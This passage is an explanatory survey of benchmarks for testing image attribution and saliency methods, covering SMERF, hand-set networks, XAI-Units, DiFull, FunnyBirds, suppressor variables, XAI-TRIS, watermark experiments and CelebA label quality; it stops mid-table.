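*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark that trains a network to follow a chosen rule and then checks its behaviour on every combination of cues. The images are black, 64 pixels wide, and contain up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

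Two of the seven rules are simple and depend on a single object. In one, the label is 1 if the large box is present. In the other, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B. The five complex rules involve several objects. One gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. The other four are conditional. In one of these, for example, the label depends on the small box when the large box is present and on the letter otherwise.

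After training, Kim and colleagues test the network on new images of each combination that the rule covers. Since many combinations differ in only one object, the results show which objects change the prediction. A network that had learned to use the letter instead of the large box would misclassify the images where the two indicate different classes. The answer key then lists the relevant and irrelevant objects for each combination.

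Kim and colleagues scored ten leading methods, some in several versions, by relevance mass, and counted a mass above 0.5 on the relevant objects as a success. On the simple rules, most methods exceeded this on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded on every combination with both relevant and irrelevant objects. Scores fell as the number of objects grew, even though the rule stayed the same, because some relevance moved to the irrelevant objects.

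Every method's average fell on the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5, and Grad-CAM's average dropped more than theirs. No method succeeded on all combinations, except a version of LRP on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Scores fell further when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. Every method then scored far below 0.5 on its worst combination, even for the simple rules.

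Some of these differences come from the benchmark. Here too the background is black, so methods that multiply by the input cannot lose points by marking it. None of the four methods that failed on the simple rules multiplies by the input.

The answer key also conflicts with how some methods define relevance. Under the conditional rule described above, 13 of 15 method versions scored lowest on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. Only the large box counts as relevant in the key, because the letter has no effect while the box is there. But without the box, the letter would decide the label, and SHAP includes such cases in its calculation. Suppose the score for label 1 is 0.5 on an empty image, 1 with the letter alone, and 0 with the large box, with or without the letter. Adding the letter raises the score by 0.5 if the box is absent and by 0 if it is present, an average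 of 0.25. Adding the box lowers it by 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.75. An exact SHAP calculation would give a quarter of the relevance to the letter, which would count as an error under the key. This conflict cannot justify most of the methods' results, though, because they gave the letter more relevance than the box.

The networks also don't match the rules perfectly. Their accuracy was at or near 100% for most combinations but only 90% for one, so the key is probably wrong for some of that combination's images. Kim and colleagues also had to use a larger network for the complex rules, so the rule and the network changed together. They found the same decline with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, so network size is unlikely to be the main cause.

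### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues built a network that identifies the most common colour in an image, and set its weights by hand instead of training it. Each image contains several patches, each in a different colour, on a dark grey background. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and uses the count as that colour's score.

The basic component responds to one whole number $N$. With $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, it is

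$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Take $N = 5$. If $x = 5$, then $I_{>4}$ is 1 and $I_{>5}$ is 0, so $I_5 = 1$. If $x = 6$, both are 1 and cancel out, and if $x = 4$, both are 0. To detect a colour with the red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, the network combines three of these components:

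$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. The remaining layers add up the detections. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, a little over half as many weights as ResNet-8, a small standard network.

Each pixel in a patch adds one to the count for its colour, so all the pixels in the patch are equally relevant. The network converts the counts into probabilities that sum to 1, so pixels of other colours lower the probability of the explained colour. The key therefore includes the sign of the relevance as well as its location. Zhang and colleagues gave each method an F1 score, which combines the share of relevance on the relevant pixels with how fully the map covers them. They counted a score below 0.5 as a failure.

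Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with a baseline in the exact colour of the background.
- LIME failed with one algorithm for cutting the image into patches, narrowly passed with a second, and did better with SAM, a neural network that finds the outlines of objects. Since LIME scores whole patches, one that crosses an object's edge also marks some of the background.
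- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with SHAP, passed when the scoring ignored signs. It failed when Zhang and colleagues scored positive and negative relevance separately, because it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
- Grad-CAM passed on positive relevance, against a blurred key that allowed for its coarse maps.

The exact baseline guarantees that integrated gradients puts no relevance on the background. This is an extreme case of the advantage the method had on the grey floor of CLEVR-XAI. In effect, the baseline encodes where the background is, and nobody can supply this information for an ordinary photograph.

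A hand-set network also differs from a trained one. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method that is supposed to work on any network of a given type must also work on theirs. A single failure would then refute the general claim, though a pass would do little to prove it. However, the failure may involve a feature that trained networks probably rarely have, which is a response to a very narrow range of brightness. $I_5$ rises from 0 at $x = 4$ to 1 at $x = 5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 6$, so every relevant pixel is at the tip of a spike. The slope is positive on one side of the tip and negative on the other, which makes the gradient there almost useless for measuring the pixel's contribution.

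Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *XAI-Units*. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one type of behaviour, and trained ordinary networks on the same data. The inputs are tables of numbers, not images. They calculated the correct explanations by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0, and measuring the change in the output. The table shows the mean squared error of three methods, first on the hand-set network and then on the trained one. Shapley sampling estimates the same averages as SHAP from random combinations of inputs.

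| Behaviour | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| True if any input is true | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.010 / 0.034 |

In the hand-set network for cancelling inputs, the cancellation switches off a ReLU unit, so the gradient is zero for both inputs and neither gets any relevance. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, which lets some of the signal through. The contrast is even greater in the last row, where the error of gradient × input is about fifty times as large on the hand-set network as on the trained one. A method's failure on a hand-set network is therefore a poor guide to how badly the method will do on a trained network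 that follows the same rule.

The errors were more often larger on the trained networks. Some of the difference probably comes from the key, since a trained network follows the intended rule only approximately.

XAI-Units also exposed a fault in how Captum, a popular software library, implements DeepLIFT. Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 in a test with irrelevant inputs. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues added the normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend and applied the method to the model's scores instead of the probabilities computed from them. A low benchmark score may therefore be due to a programming mistake rather than a weakness of the method.

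For images, Lee and colleagues returned to trained networks and treated a mask of the foreground as the correct explanation. The images show geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every foreground appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods put about 95% of the relevance on the foreground in a convolutional network, but only about 70% in a transformer. When certain foregrounds usually appeared with certain backgrounds, the convolutional network's share fell to about 50%. Lee and colleagues attribute this fall to the network using the background, and suggest that the transformer scored lower on balanced images because it lacks a built-in preference for local patterns. The mask alone cannot confirm this, so this part of XAI-Units does not solve the original problem of checking which features a trained network uses.

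### Disconnecting parts of the image

Another approach keeps the trained network and restricts which parts of the image can affect the score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) does this for grids of photographs. The usual grid test, here with four photographs, counts relevance outside the explained class's tile as an error, even though the whole grid feeds into the score. In one grid with two kinds of dog, features of one dog influenced the score for the other, so a heatmap that marked both dogs may have been correct.

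In Rao and colleagues' DiFull setting, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns patterns into class scores. Each head has no connection to the other three tiles, so any relevance a method assigns to those tiles when explaining that head's score must be wrong, whatever the network learned in training. Rao and colleagues put images of the same class in the top left and bottom right tiles to catch methods that mark anything resembling the explained class. They tested VGG19 and ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet, with 2,000 heatmaps per method.

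Gradient-based methods put nearly all their relevance in the correct tile. This was inevitable, because changing a disconnected tile cannot affect the score, so the score's gradient there is zero. Occlusion did well for the same reason.

Grad-CAM often marked both tiles of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. The gradient is zero in the disconnected tiles, but averaging gives each pattern a single weight, which Grad-CAM multiplies by the pattern's strength at every position, including those in the disconnected tiles. If the two tiles contained the same photograph, they would receive identical relevance, so at most half of the total could be in the correct tile. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each position by its own gradient, avoided the error. This supports Arras and colleagues, who attributed Grad-CAM's poor result in CLEVR-XAI to the same averaging.

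RISE did well on about half of the grids and poorly on the rest. Rao and colleagues blame its random masks, which often leave pixels inside and outside the correct tile visible together. RISE also gives positive values to pixels with no effect, and in three disconnected tiles these values may add up to a large share of the total.

DiFull cannot show whether a heatmap is correct within the tile. A map that covers the correct tile evenly gets a perfect score, and so does the plain gradient, however noisy it is. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass. On the ordinary grid, gradient-based methods were almost as likely to assign relevance to pixels outside the correct tile as to pixels inside it. Blurring the maps from integrated gradients raised their score there above Grad-CAM's, so the noisy maps did contain information about where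 the class was.

LRP also passed, but two networks that always give the same output can have different LRP maps if they are written differently. Rao and colleagues constructed an example in which pixels with no influence on the score received high relevance.

Rao and colleagues also found similar results in a milder version, in which each head can receive some information from neighbouring tiles. This is some evidence that the results carry over to ordinary networks, which don't have disconnected tiles.

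### Removing parts without creating unfamiliar images

Instead of controlling what the network uses, researchers can measure it by removing a part of the image and recording the change in the score. For an image $x$ and a part $S_j$, the importance is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without the part. The drawback is that removal usually creates an image unlike anything in the training data. If someone paints a grey rectangle over a beak, the score may fall because the network has never seen a bird with a grey rectangle on its face, and not because it needs the beak.

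Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such unfamiliar images in their hand-set network, where they knew the correct answer. They added channels that respond to any colour outside the intended set and feed into the counts through random connections. They then ranked the attribution methods by three popular metrics that involve changing pixels, and compared each ranking with the one based on the correct answer. Insertion adds pixels in order of relevance, and deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of $N$ pixels and checks whether the change in the network's output matches their total relevance. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

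| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three scores became less reliable when the network responded unpredictably, and insertion became useless. But insertion agreed only moderately with the key even when the network responded predictably, so unfamiliar images are not its only weakness. The effect may be larger or smaller in trained networks, because Zhang and colleagues chose the random response themselves.

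Hooker and colleagues retrained the network after removing pixels so that the altered images would not be unfamiliar to it, but this tests a new network. *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, tests the original network, using rendered images of 50 species of artificial birds. Each bird has five removable parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Each species is one of the 2,592 possible combinations, picked at random. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. The software can render the same scene again without the beak, for example, so the removal leaves no hole or grey patch.

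The training images also include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit only one species, that species is the correct answer. If they fit several, the network learns to give each of them the same probability. Because the network has been trained on birds without beaks, a fall in a bird's score when its beak is removed is much more likely to reflect the importance of the beak.

Hesse and colleagues add up the relevance within each part and score every combination of method and network in three ways. Completeness depends mainly on whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction and whether removing them changes it, with a penalty for marking unimportant parts. Correctness is the rank correlation between the relevance of the parts and the measured values $g_j$, rescaled so that a random ranking gets 0.5. Contrastivity compares heatmaps for two other species,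 each of which shares two parts with the bird in the picture. The heatmap for each species should give more relevance to that species' two shared parts than the other heatmap does.

The table shows the average of the three scores for methods that work on any network. ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
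| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

BagNet scored highest of all 24 combinations, at 0.90. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap describes its calculation well. A version of LRP for transformers came second. ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by pointing to similar patches in the training images, scored only 0.48, and 26% of the patches it picked out in the test images didn't touch any part of the bird.

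LIME's low average is misleading. LIME was about as good as integrated gradients on completeness, but the other two scores require meaningful importance values for the parts, which it did not provide. Grad-CAM came first among these methods on VGG16 but third on ResNet-50, another sign that the network affects the ranking.

Correctness was a weak point for every method. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods don't convey relative importance reliably, or that a heatmap is too simple a description of what the network does. The reference values $g_j$ may also be partly responsible. The dataset has only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so four of the five parts are usually enough to identify a bird. The chance that another species matches a bird in every part but one ranges from about 4% when that part is the eyes to 14% when it is the tail. Removing one part should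 therefore have little effect on a well-trained network's prediction, so the five values of $g_j$ may all be small and their order partly accidental. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same formula for importance in their 2026 framework. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, which made some species identical and reduced the number of species from 50 to 47. A ResNet-50 trained on the silhouettes had an F1 score of 0.89. They argue that its errors don't invalidate the key, because the key describes what the network does, whether or not its answer is correct. They also extended the approach to time series, by tracing the outline of each silhouette, and to tables of numbers. They tested nine explanation methods across the three kinds of data, six of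 them on the silhouettes, and report significant limitations in current techniques.

This key measures the network's own behaviour, which accuracy on a synthetic dataset cannot do. One of the key's two limits is that it gives every pixel of a part the same importance, so a map that correctly marks only the tip of a wing loses points.

Second, the formula removes one part at a time, so it fails when either of two cues is enough, as in the toy eyeglasses detector. Both lenses get a $g_j$ of zero, and the key would penalise a map that correctly marks them. The same would happen if either the central or the edge object were enough for a network classifying the images of Zhang and colleagues. Removing parts in every combination would show that each cue is sufficient. For a bird with five parts, this takes only 2⁵ = 32 images, most of which should resemble the training images of a network trained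 on birds with missing parts.

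## Backgrounds and noise that share information with the target

Even researchers who know exactly how a network computes its score can disagree about what a correct heatmap should mark. Much of the disagreement concerns suppressor variables, inputs that are unrelated to the label by themselves but help the model cancel noise in another input. In photographs, the background is often a suppressor. Suppose a network has to tell white cars from grey ones under varying light. A white car in the shade can look the same as a grey car in the sun, so the network is more accurate if it compares the car with the road. The road is unrelated to the car's colour, but an accurate network has to use it, and a heatmap may mark it.

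### Two pixels with the same noise

Take an image with two pixels, one for the car and one for the road. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the lighting $n$ is independent of it:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

A network given only $x_2$ can only guess $y$, and one given only $x_1$ makes mistakes when the noise is strong. The best predictor is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $y$. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of $x_1$, although $x_2$ contains no information about $y$.

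If $y = 1$ and $n = 0.5$, the pixels are $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, which is the road, so gradient × input gives them 1.5 and −0.5. These add up to the score of 1, and in absolute value a quarter of the relevance is on the road. If $n$ were 3, the values would be 4 and −3, and the road's share would rise to 43% although the score would still be 1.

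Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version in which the noise in the two pixels has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best classifier then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In the example above, $c = 1$ and $s_1 = s_2$. With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1 = 3s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative pixel's. Keeping only the highest-ranked pixels therefore doesn't remove the suppressor and may remove the informative pixel.

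Wilming and colleagues calculated each method's output for this classifier. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all assign the suppressor some relevance when the noise is correlated. LRP does too, because for a linear model it reduces to the weights. Counterfactual explanations, which are based on the smallest change to the input that flips the decision, also involve changing $x_2$ in this case.

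A few methods assign the suppressor exactly zero importance. Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, measures the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output equals $y$, which has covariance 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. FIRM and M-plots average the model's output over all images with a given value of $x_2$, and this average is the same for every value. Wilming and colleagues point out that the successful methods all use statistics of the training data as well as the model. Using such statistics isn't sufficient, however, since a version of SHAP that takes the correlations into account still assigned importance to the suppressor.

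### Block shapes on three kinds of background

*Theoretical Behavior* covers only two inputs and a linear model. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), used 64 inputs, but its tasks were also linear. It found that many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present, and that methods based on Pattern did best. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) added three non-linear tasks using tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris.

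In the linear task, one class has a T-shaped tetromino near the top left and the other has an L-shaped one near the bottom right. The shape is added to a noisy background. In the multiplicative task, the shape scales the brightness of the background instead. In a third task, the shapes appear in random positions and orientations. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and each shape either brightens or darkens the background. The label depends on whether both shapes have the same effect, so neither shape is informative alone. In all four tasks, the answer key comes from the positions of the shapes.

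The backgrounds are white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so a pixel next to the T does not help estimate the noise underneath the T. An ideal network ignores that pixel, and a heatmap should too, under any definition of relevance. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside the T indicates roughly how bright the T's own pixels would have been without the shape. The network can subtract this estimate, just as $f$ subtracts $x_2$, but the key still counts relevance on that pixel as an error.

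*XAI-TRIS* tested sixteen methods, including LIME, LRP and variants of SHAP, on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. It also scored random maps and edge detectors as baselines. The popular methods often did not score significantly better than these. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to deep networks, also had weaknesses on the non-linear tasks.

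The maps also differed greatly between the three networks. The key comes from the data and is the same for every network, so it cannot show whether some maps were wrong or the networks used different pixels.

*XAI-TRIS* thus turned the resemblance that Adebayo and colleagues had noticed between some heatmaps and edge maps into a baseline with a score of its own. A typical edge detector, the Laplace filter, compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

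$$L_i = \Big|\,4x_i - \sum_{j \in \text{neighbours}} x_j\,\Big|$$

In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and $L_i$ is small, except along the outline of the tetromino, so the filter can find the shape without any classifier. In white noise, neighbours differ everywhere, so the shape stands out less.

If a heatmap only matches the edge filter's score, that score is no evidence that the heatmap contains information about the network. The heatmap may still be faithful, because an accurate network and an edge filter can both respond to the same outline. Distinguishing a faithful map from an edge map requires test images with conspicuous edges that the network ignores, such as those of the irrelevant objects in CLEVR-XAI. Tests on faces also need a baseline that marks fixed positions, because facial parts are usually in the same places across images.

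### Lesions on artificial noise and on brain scans

The background can also change which method performs best. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) generated images with identical artificial lesions on two backgrounds, Perlin noise (a cloudy computer-generated texture) and real slices from brain MRI scans. One class of images had no lesions, and the other had two dark round spots, each 10 pixels across. The outline of the brain was the same on both backgrounds.

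They trained a convolutional network on each set and compared eight methods on 200 images with lesions. The plain gradient did fairly well on both backgrounds. The LRP rule that includes negative contributions did well on the scans but less well on Perlin noise, while PatternNet did better on Perlin noise. Maps from PatternNet, guided backpropagation and Deconvnet mostly reproduced the background. A more realistic background was therefore harder for some methods but not others, whereas Kim and colleagues found that scores generally fell when they replaced black backgrounds with photographs.

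One of the three scores, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), hardly separated the methods. It is the probability that a random lesion pixel has more relevance than a random background pixel. The two lesions cover only about 157 of the 26,880 pixels. If 1% of the background pixels, or 267, outrank every lesion pixel, the AUC is still 0.99, even though none of the 157 highest-ranked pixels lies in a lesion. Budding and colleagues relied more on scores that depend mostly on the highest-ranked pixels.

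The gradient, the same LRP rule and PatternAttribution sometimes showed lesions in images that had none, mostly on the scans. This error is more worrying, but the scores don't cover it because they can only be computed for images that contain a lesion.

The background may not be the only cause of the differences. The networks averaged 98% accuracy on Perlin noise and 94% on the scans, so they may also have learned to detect the lesions in different ways. Budding and colleagues presented the study as a workshop poster. They used one network per background and ran each method at close to its default settings. The study is good evidence that a ranking can change with the background, but weak evidence for any particular ranking.

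The lesions also create suppressors. The researchers made the lesions by multiplying the background by a factor below 1, so the brightness of a lesion pixel depends on the tissue underneath. A network can distinguish a lesion from naturally dark tissue by comparing it with its surroundings. Some of the relevance around the lesions may therefore accurately reflect what the network uses, even though it is wrong according to the key.

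### Watermarks that networks learned to use, ignore or never saw

A newer experiment shows that a heatmap may reveal little about the role of a conspicuous feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. Some images had a translucent watermark in the upper part. In the confounded version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In the balanced version, half of each class had it. A third version had no watermarks.

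As expected, the networks trained on confounded images separated dogs from cats less well on balanced images (AUC 0.79) than on similarly confounded ones (0.92). The networks trained on balanced images had an AUC of about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five methods (integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, Deconvnet and two LRP rules) to the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and divided the average relevance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever set of images the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training images had been confounded or balanced explained 2% or 3%. The ratio was highest for the networks that had never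 seen a watermark in training.

They conclude that heatmaps mainly follow salience, meaning brightness and contrast in the test image, and depend far less on a feature's role in training. The comparison between confounded and balanced training supports this well, because those networks behaved clearly differently but produced almost the same heatmaps.

The heatmaps may still have been faithful. Processing the watermark can help a network trained on balanced images, because the network can then subtract it from the fur underneath. Even the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had one, with AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark affected them too. Heatmaps that mark the watermark could therefore be partly right in all three cases. But someone looking at a heatmap could not tell whether the network was using the watermark as a shortcut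 or harmlessly removing it as noise, which is usually what they want to know.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the code for brightness, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest. The pictures looked the same, and the new networks were about as accurate. But the gradient-based version of SHAP and one LRP rule now gave the watermarked area less relevance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did so for two of the three training versions. This is plausible for methods that scale relevance by the pixel's value, as gradient × input does, because a bright watermark now has values near zero. The Laplace filter gives the same result under both codes, so edges alone cannot explain these maps. Deconvnet and the other LRP rule still gave the watermark more relevance, as the Laplace filter did.

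### Whether relevance on a suppressor is an error

In the two-pixel example, one heatmap can be judged by both standards. If relevance means association with the label, only $x_1$ should be marked relevant. If it means use by the model, one can set each pixel to 0 and measure the change in the model's score, as the tests with removable bird parts do. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to −0.5, so its contribution is 1.5. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the score from 1 to 1.5, so its contribution is −0.5.

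| Heatmap | Relevance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Share on $x_1$, by size | Error on $x_2$ in the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.5 and −0.5 | 75% | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 and 0 | 100% | 0.5 |

Gradient × input matches the removal test exactly, but a quarter of its relevance mass counts as misplaced under the association key. Pattern matches the association key perfectly but misses the effect of $x_2$ on the score.

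Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. An April 2026 version of the paper gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct for this. A doctor who sees that age is "important" may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age. They also object that removal tests cannot settle whether a suppressor, such as age in this example, should count as important. Removing it makes the model less accurate, so these tests automatically reward methods that credit it.

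People who define relevance as use by the model can accept all of this and still call the heatmap correct, because the weight of −1 is part of the model and changing only $x_2$ changes the score. In a network with hand-set weights, where the correct explanation is derived from the computation, $x_2$ would have to count as relevant. On this definition, the doctor's mistake would be to take the heatmap as describing the disease rather than the model.

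Haufe and colleagues question even the claim that such a model "uses" the suppressor. In the two-pixel example, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. If someone dims the light in the real scene, both pixels darken by the same amount and the score stays the same. The score changes if someone edits only the road in the picture. Whether the model uses the road therefore depends on which of these changes is meant.

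A debate about SHAP involves the same choice. To calculate a pixel's contribution, SHAP must fill in the pixels it treats as missing. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known pixels, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given the known pixels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the interventional version as "true to the model", because it credits only features that the model uses, and the conditional version as "true to the data", because it preserves the correlations among the inputs.

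If $n$ averages zero, the interventional values in the two-pixel example are 1.5 and −0.5, the same as gradient × input. For the conditional version, suppose also that $n$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score is then 0 given only $x_2$, the same as with no information, and $\tanh(1.5) = 0.905$ given only $x_1 = 1.5$. Adding $x_2$ therefore contributes 0 if it comes first and 0.095 if it comes second, an average of about 0.05, which leaves about 0.95 for $x_1$. The conditional version is true to the data, but it still gives the suppressor some credit, though less than the interventional version does, even though the suppressor has no association with the label.

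According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur and can give correlated inputs implausibly large values, such as 4 and −3 for a score of 1. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes from two applications that neither version is right in general.

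The association standard has its own problem when inputs interact. In the XOR task of *XAI-TRIS*, each pixel of the T is as likely to be brighter as darker in either class. No single pixel is associated with the label, so a strict reading of the standard would rule out every pixel, including those of the shapes that determine the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that combinations of variables can carry information that none of them carries alone. Counting a pixel as important if it is associated with the label once the other pixels are known would admit the shapes, but it would also readmit the suppressor, because $x_2$ determines $y$ exactly once $x_1$ is known. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their definition considered one feature at a time and that interactions needed further work.

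*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a method for such cases called PatternLocal. It first fits a simple linear formula to the model near one image, as LIME does. It then applies the formula to similar training images and measures how strongly each part of the image varies with the result. In a small XOR problem with an added suppressor, LIME and the gradient gave the suppressor substantial relevance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also consistently outperformed other methods on *XAI-TRIS*.

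PatternLocal succeeds by the association standard, which the *XAI-TRIS* answer key uses for suppressors. For the two-pixel model, it would give $x_2$ zero, as Pattern does, and a user would wrongly infer that editing $x_2$ has no effect. The method also needs representative training data and a way of dividing images into parts that works across images. Such a division is harder to find for photographs than for shapes in fixed places.

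The positions are closer than they appear from the benchmarks. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods are designed to find the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. An engineer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses $x_2$. An employer checking a hiring model needs to know more, because a weight on sex may either exploit a link between sex and the label or remove the influence of sex from another input. A heatmap shows sex as relevant in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on how sex relates to the label and to the other inputs.

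## How CelebA was built and labelled, and what that does to a test

Researchers who place a tetromino on a noisy background know which pixels reveal the class. Nobody planned how CelebA's labels relate to the rest of each photograph, so researchers have to work this out afterwards, from labels whose origin is largely undocumented. Label errors, correlations between attributes, unlabelled differences between photographs and the choice of people in the dataset can all make a correct heatmap look wrong or a wrong one look correct.

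### The photographs, the labels and the masks

Liu, Luo, Wang and Tang released CelebA in 2015 for training networks to recognise facial attributes. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, collected from the web. Each image has 40 yes-or-no labels. Some describe a feature in a particular place, such as Eyeglasses, Blond Hair or Mouth Slightly Open, while others, such as Young, Attractive and Male, describe the whole face. Each image also has five landmarks marking the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. A copy of the readme on DagsHub, a site for sharing datasets, lists two versions of every image, the original from the web and a crop with the face aligned to a standard position.

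CelebA-HQ is a subset of 30,000 images at 1024 × 1024 pixels. CelebAMask-HQ adds masks for 19 categories, including hair, nose, skin, hats and jewellery, at 512 × 512 pixels. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, found masks that correspond directly to 17 of the 40 attributes.

These collections are well suited to testing explanations. When an attribute names a part of the face, a mask of that part can serve as a provisional answer key. Since each face has 40 labels, researchers can explain "smiling" and "blond hair" on the same photograph and check that the heatmaps differ, much as CLEVR-XAI pairs several questions with one scene. Because the faces are aligned, researchers can average heatmaps over thousands of them, although alignment also favours a heatmap that marks the same place every time. The collection also contains real shortcuts, because many attributes are much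 more common in one gender than in the other.

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) treats the label Male as a record of how someone classified a person's appearance, which may differ from the person's sex or gender identity. Serianni and colleagues note that the standard behind the label is unclear. If the labellers went by makeup, beards and hair length, a network that uses lipstick to predict Male may be following their criterion, so it is debatable whether to call this a shortcut.

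### Labels that are wrong or follow an unstated rule

CelebA's creators wrote only that a professional labelling company supplied the labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) tested how reliable such labels can be. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the cropped images for all 40 attributes. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for 12 attributes, and on 85% or less for 20.

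Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph of a face, often with different editing. The two labels in a pair should match, but every attribute had some contradictions, from 10 pairs for Eyeglasses to 860 for Pointy Nose. Rare attributes produce few contradictions even if the labels are random, so the researchers divided the number of contradictions by the number expected from random labelling:

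$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)\,N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $p$ is the share of images labelled "yes". About half of the images are labelled Smiling, so random labels would contradict each other in about 2,534 pairs. The actual number was 196, which gives an inconsistency of 0.08.

For the 12 attributes with high agreement, two people then checked at least 500 images with each CelebA label and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows some of the results.

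| Attribute | Annotators agreed | Inconsistency in duplicates | Wrong among "yes" | Wrong among "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
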